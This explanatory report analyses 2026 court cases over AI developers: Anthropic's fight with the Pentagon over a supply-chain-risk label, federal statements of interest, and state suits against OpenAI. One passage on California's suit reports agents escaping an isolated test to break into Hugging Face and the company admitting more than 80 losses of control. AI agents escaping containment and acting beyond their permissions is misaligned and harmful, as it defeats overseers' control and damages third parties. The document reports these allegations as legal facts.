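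She also ruled that Anthropic had deserved a hearing before the punishment, that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to cut it off from every military contractor. Anthropic lost on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and on some claims against individual agencies.

Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier and that judges owe it deference on security, and she did not order it to buy Claude. But she wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

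### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit first considered the dispute in April, when three judges refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and sped up the case. But they called the harm "relatively contained" and weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI technology during an active conflict.

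Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. "Relatively contained" can still be a reasonable description, because Judge Lin had blocked the widest measures two weeks earlier and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law.

At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September they ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Fifteen amicus briefs supported Anthropic, including some by retired military leaders and 149 former judges, and one supported the government.

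#### What counts as a supply chain risk

The majority's reading of the 2018 law went as follows:

1. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use.
2. To manipulate can simply mean to arrange, operate or control skilfully, and to deny can mean to refuse.
3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had already stopped it from doing what government users asked.
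4. Anthropic can therefore be a supply chain risk even if it means no harm. In the majority's words, the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the second step. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that Congress was worried about people who use deception to subvert a system.

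The difference matters to any company that limits how customers use its products. Suppose a mapping company openly forbids using its software to guide weapons and builds the software to block that use. The Pentagon could treat the company as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading if it thought the limit unreasonable, but not under Henderson's, because the company had been open about the limit.

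CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a law against foreign spying into a way of coercing suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's record describes the threats it had in mind. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010. The change is good evidence that the harm need not come from an enemy, but weaker evidence that it need not be deliberate.

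#### Speech or a contract term?

The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but it saw "no causal connection between the two". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a law professor's post, quotes the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still hired it. Negotiations also continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Henderson did not decide this question, because she read the law as not authorising the exclusion.

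On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly about the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion, but lets an agency head delay it for an urgent national security reason.

### The government's case

Some of the Pentagon's concerns were reasonable, though Judge Lin's order makes its reasons look like pretexts. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as having to ask a private company for permission during a battle.

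Claude's training raises a separate problem. Anthropic trains it on broad principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and nobody can be sure how a model will apply them to an unfamiliar military task. This would be a concern even if Anthropic were not hostile and had no secret access. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests.

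The democratic objection to citizen suits also applies here, because voters have no say in Anthropic's terms of service. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He filed the only amicus brief for the government in Washington.

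These arguments justify removing Claude from military systems. They also justify some control over contractors, since the Pentagon could cancel its own agreement and still receive Claude inside another company's product. They do not justify Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, which on its face would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting, and the D.C. Circuit did not uphold anything that broad.

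### The same facts in two courts

| Fact | Judge Lin | The D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on Claude's use | The two military limits exist only in the contract, and Anthropic cannot enforce them technically | Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself |
| Refused government requests | Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem at the CDC, which was using the commercial version | Restrictions had blocked government users more than once |
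| Anthropic's question about a military operation | An unnamed executive made a comment to a software supplier, and Amodei then confirmed that Anthropic had no objection | The dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed |
| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Direct evidence of a wish to punish speech | Colourful rhetoric about a contract dispute |
| Timing | The punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement | The punishment came a day after Anthropic's final refusal |

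The last row describes a single event, the statement Amodei published on 26 February refusing the Pentagon's terms. Because he spoke publicly and refused at the same time, the timing cannot show whether the speech or the refusal provoked the government, although both courts relied on that timing.

### Why did the courts disagree?

The different statutes explain much of the conflict. Anthropic is easier to describe as "any person" who might "manipulate" a product than as "an adversary" who might "subvert" one, so each court could be right about the statute it applied. Judge Lin was also reviewing a much broader set of measures. But the same First Amendment applies in both courts, and they reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted.

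The procedural stage of the cases explains the courts' different results only in spring. In March and April both courts were making temporary decisions, which depend partly on which side would suffer more from waiting. Henderson took part in refusing Anthropic's request in April but voted for the company in September, so her April vote was a poor guide to her view of the law. Both courts had made final rulings on the merits by the end of September.

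Evidence may have mattered more. On the constitutional claims, Judge Lin could consider sworn statements that were not in the Pentagon's file, and she ruled three months after the D.C. Circuit heard argument. The government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed, which she considered a damaging admission. If that risk existed under any contract, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. That is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit majority's conclusion that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused those terms. The government's retreat on secret access would have helped Anthropic less there, because the majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions.

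The courts also placed the burden of proof on different parties. Judge Lin required the government to show that it would have acted even without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that the speech caused the government's action. When the same statement is both speech and a refusal, the party that has to prove which one led the government to act is likely to lose.

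The majority said it owed the Pentagon "more deference" on assessments of national security, as the Supreme Court had in *TikTok*. That makes sense for whether Claude is dangerous, which the Pentagon can judge better than a court. But whether Hegseth wanted to punish a critic is a question of motive, which judges routinely decide in employment and discrimination cases.

The simplest explanation is the judges. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. President Biden appointed Lin, and President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson to the D.C. Circuit. If judges voted independently at the rates in the New York Times tally, a panel of two Trump appointees and one other Republican appointee would side with the government about 95% of the time. The government loses about 75% of district court rulings.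 Without considering the facts of the case, these rates give this exact split a probability of about 70%.

Politics does not always divide judges in security cases. Before *TikTok* reached the Supreme Court, appointees of Presidents Reagan, Obama and Trump had unanimously upheld the law in the D.C. Circuit. Congress had named TikTok in that statute, so there was little doubt that it had authorised the government's action. In Anthropic's case, the judges had to decide whether Congress meant a general law to reach an American company that was open about its limits. A judge's general attitude to executive power can matter more when the statute is unclear. This fits Epstein and colleagues' conjecture that the outcomes of security cases depend on what Congress has authorised.

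### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic argues in its petition to the full D.C. Circuit that the September ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's.

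On 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed a panel that had sided with the executive. Those cases are weak evidence unless we know how many similar requests the court refused, and it rarely rehears cases. But Democratic presidents appointed most of its active judges, and a Republican appointee has already written a dissent they could adopt.

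The government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, and no Ninth Circuit ruling had been reported by late November. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

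## How far can courts check AI developers the government supports?

Courts can fine a developer that the federal government supports, make it pay damages, or order it to change its conduct. In most lawsuits the government can only try to persuade the judge not to. But its support can reduce what the developer pays to settle before any judge rules, and it probably matters most when a court is considering an order that would stop the developer's work. States are the main check on this influence because their attorneys general don't answer to the Justice Department. At least eleven state attorneys general sued OpenAI in 2026.

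### Ways to restrain a developer

The first three rows of the table are kinds of lawsuit, and the last is a remedy that plaintiffs can seek in any of them.

| Route | Example | What federal support can alter most |
|---|---|---|
| Private damages suit | Publishers and authors against OpenAI | The judge's view of the law, and the plaintiff's will to keep fighting |
| Citizen suit | *NAACP v. xAI* | The plaintiff's right to sue |
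| State enforcement | Colorado's repealed AI law, and the state suits against OpenAI | The state's will to keep fighting, and whether its law survives |
| Order that changes conduct | The NAACP's request to stop xAI's turbines | The facts about harm to the public, and so the remedy |

The government has the least control over damages suits, because its argument for ending citizen suits does not apply to them. It can still give its view of the law, but that matters less when the dispute is about facts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, after a dozen earlier ones, for people who say that OpenAI's products harmed them. The Justice Department has no special knowledge of what ChatGPT told a particular user or what the user did next.

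xAI faces a damages suit in Mississippi as well. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* describes a class action by residents who say that noise from the turbines costs them sleep and has lowered the value of their homes. That case could continue even if an appeals court let the government end the NAACP's.

In a citizen suit, the government disputes the plaintiff's right to sue. In a state enforcement case, it can attack the state's law, as it did in Colorado, or make the case more expensive for the state. Fischer and Flynn report that in September the department backed the media company Paramount Skydance, which wanted a $1.88 billion bond from the state attorneys general trying to block its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Such a bond covers a defendant's losses if a court temporarily stops it from acting and the plaintiff later loses.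 Federal rules exempt the United States, but not the states, from posting one. A developer could also demand a bond if a state asked a federal court to halt its data centre.

Federal support probably matters most for orders that change conduct, because judges normally consider the public interest before granting one. The government can supply facts about that interest that the other side can't easily check. The defence officials' declarations in *Qualcomm* are the best example so far. A jury deciding how much a developer owes a family does not weigh national security in the same way.

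### What support is worth in a settlement

Most civil cases settle, and the price depends on what both sides expect a court to do. Suppose a group of authors claims $10 billion from a developer, and both sides think the authors have a 50% chance of winning all of it:

50% × $10 billion = $5 billion

The government then files a brief for the developer, and both sides lower their estimate to 40%:

40% × $10 billion = $4 billion

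The developer has saved $1 billion, though no judge has ruled. If the parties settle at that price, the case will not appear in any count of court rulings.

The saving depends on the authors taking the brief seriously. Suppose a trial would cost each side $200 million. Before the brief, the authors would accept anything above $4.8 billion and the developer would pay up to $5.2 billion, so they could settle. If only the developer changes its estimate, it will now pay at most $4.2 billion, but the authors will still insist on at least $4.8 billion. The case then goes to trial, so the government's support has given the judge more say over the outcome.

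A lower chance of winning is more likely to end a small claim. A family with a $1 million claim, a 50% chance and legal costs of $450,000 can expect to gain $50,000. At 40% it can expect to lose $50,000 and would do better to drop the case, whereas the same ten-point drop cost the authors a fifth of their settlement.

Nobody has measured how much a statement of interest moves such estimates. Ten points is probably too much for one brief in a trial court, since two judges reacted in opposite ways to nearly identical federal advice about rent-pricing software. A shift that large is more plausible in a case that both sides expect to reach the Supreme Court, where parties the Solicitor General supports win much more often.

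### Should judges give the government's view extra weight?

Some scholars think judges should defer to the executive because it is elected, has expertise that courts lack, and makes its arguments in public. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein defended a version of this view in *Chevronizing Foreign Relations Law* (2007), arguing that when a statute affecting foreign relations is unclear, courts should accept the executive's reasonable reading because choosing between readings takes policy judgement. The title refers to the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright*, but the practical argument still applies, since a trial judge knows little about military computing or competition with China.

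Derek Jinks and Neal Katyal replied in *Disregarding Foreign Relations Law* (2007) that judges should not defer to the executive when the law exists to restrain it. Most suits against AI developers concern laws that restrain companies, so this objection applies only if the government and the company have become hard to separate.

People who regard the government as an interested party think that this is happening, and they can point to three kinds of evidence.

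The federal government buys from AI developers. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million before their dispute, and the military uses Grok in its operations.

The federal government also promotes AI developers. In its filing in the OpenAI lawsuits, the Justice Department declared a "strong interest" in developing a "robust and competitive" AI industry (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*).

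The federal government may also come to own part of the AI developers it supports. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's Sam Altman was floating a 5% stake for the government in each leading developer. These were proposals, but the government already has a rapidly growing portfolio of stakes in private companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

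An ownership stake would make the government's conflict of interest easy to measure. If the government owned 5% of a developer that lost a $10 billion case, it would bear about $500 million of the loss. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court refused to defer completely to two states' view that they had needed to break a promise to bondholders, because the states' own money was at stake. That case was about governments' own contracts, so a judge would have to extend its reasoning to apply it to a lawsuit between private parties.

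Defenders of the government's role can answer that having an interest in a case doesn't disqualify anyone from submitting their views. The statute that authorizes statements of interest exists to let the United States protect its interests, and most other amici have interests too. Defenders can also say that the government buys from developers but still opposes them at times. It tried to cut Anthropic off from military work. When AI companies asked for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That dismissal is weak evidence of independence from developers, though, because a government that wants better AI quickly would oppose a slowdown anyway.

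How much weight a judge should give the government's claims depends on their subject. The government knows better than anyone whether the military uses Grok, but it has no similar advantage on whether training a model is fair use, so a judge can assess that argument on its merits. Sag, who has no federal role in the case, thinks the department mostly got the law right. If Judge Stein agrees, he has reason to adopt the argument regardless of who made it.

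The government's claim to expertise also depends on whether its experts took part. Fischer explains that a statement of interest is supposed to give the whole government's position. However, the OpenAI filing surprised the two agencies that the law requires to give impartial advice on copyright.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Federal support for AI has not stopped states from suing the largest developer:

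| Date in 2026 | State | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to children and others while hiding serious risks |
| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, violence and suicide |
| Late October | Texas | ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children |
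| 16 November | California | OpenAI tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it |

Florida filed the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI and also named Sam Altman personally, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, damages, the company's profits from the conduct, and an order requiring the company to change that conduct. Texas has also sued both OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

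The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Besides the safety claims, the states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

OpenAI replied that it has built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said it wants policies that cover the entire industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

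*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, so party loyalty did not keep their states out of court. The group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties had already urged Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

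California's case shows how a state investigation can obtain admissions that a federal brief about the national interest cannot remove from the record. The case concerns a July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

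In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. Counting one for each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents would bring the total to about $265,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting one for each of a million misled users would bring it to $5 billion. The state also wants court orders to end the practices, and those could matter more than the fines.

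The best precedent for changing a company's conduct is Meta's $18 billion settlement in August 2026, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

The federal government could file statements of interest in these cases too, since the statute covers state courts. But it would have to persuade many judges, and the Supreme Court can review state-court rulings only on federal questions. Most of these claims rest on state consumer protection law that applies to every business. To get a federal ruling, OpenAI would need to show that the First Amendment or a federal statute protects it.

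Suppose ten state courts each have a 30% chance of ruling against a developer. If the rulings are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 97%. If federal support cuts each court's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one loss is still 89%. The real chances would be lower because judges read each other's rulings and the complaints are similar, but many separate suits are harder to defeat with one argument than a single consolidated case.

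### What a state's own solicitor general adds

If a case against a developer does reach the Supreme Court, the state's choice of lawyer could matter a great deal. Owens and Wohlfarth collected 446 cases from the 1989 to 2005 Terms in which a state was a party, and compared those argued by the state's own solicitor general's office with those argued by someone else. They matched states on a score for the resources and professionalism of their institutions, including courts and legislatures, which left 386 cases. They then estimated the state's chance of winning:

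| State's position | Argued by another lawyer | Argued by the state solicitor general's office |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | 38% | 59% |
| Petitioner | 68% | 84% |
| Respondent, with the United States on the other side | 19% | 36% |
| Petitioner, with the United States on the other side | 45% | 66% |

On these estimates, federal opposition halves a respondent state's chance of winning, from 38% to 19%, and a specialist lawyer raises it back to almost 38%. But the model adds the two effects together, and Owens and Wohlfarth did not test whether state specialists do as well against the federal Solicitor General as against other lawyers.

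The estimates also rest on only about fifty arguments by lawyers from state solicitor general's offices. Matching on institutions makes the states similar, but their cases can still differ. If these offices argue the promising cases themselves and leave weak ones to others, some of their advantage comes from the choice of cases.

Another of their results could support that suspicion. States with such an office, whether or not it argued the case, did no better than other states. Owens and Wohlfarth conclude, also plausibly, that the office helps only when it controls the litigation. Either way, their study covers only the Supreme Court, and the suits against OpenAI have barely begun in the trial courts.

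### Possible safeguards

Judges could do more to make sure that federal support for a developer works by persuasion.

The most useful safeguard would be for courts to test security declarations. In the xAI case, a judge weighing an order to stop the turbines could ask how much of the military's Grok runs on power from Southaven, how long a move to another data centre would take, and whether a partial shutdown would be enough. The judge could also let the NAACP's lawyers question the official who signed the declaration, and hear classified answers in private. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows why such testing is useful, because the Pentagon's claim that the company could sabotage Claude failed once there was evidence against it. These questions avoid most of the main objection, that judges are poorly placed to second-guess the military, because a judge can accept that the military needs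 Grok and still ask whether it needs these turbines.

Inviting opposing briefs would help most when the plaintiff has little money. Judge Stein already has dozens of amicus briefs, and the New York Times can afford to answer the government, but a family suing over a chatbot may not be able to. A judge who receives a federal brief for the developer in such a case could appoint an experienced lawyer to answer it, though the lawyer would have to work unpaid unless someone funded the work.

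The justices could let an amicus for the other side argue whenever the Solicitor General does, but this would probably achieve the least. The Solicitor General's minutes usually come out of the supported party's share, and nobody has shown that extra argument time changes votes.

Disclosure would address the suspicion of favours more directly. Courts could require a short statement with each federal filing in a private case, listing the companies that supplied drafts or analysis, the agencies the department consulted, and any federal contract with a party or stake in one. House Democrats have asked the department for similar information about the OpenAI filing. Officials would object that this exposes confidential discussions, and a list of meetings cannot prove that a company influenced anyone. Still, the burden is small. Disclosure is also the safeguard most likely to affect settlements,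 because plaintiffs who learned that a developer had helped write the government's brief might hold out for more, expecting a judge to discount it.
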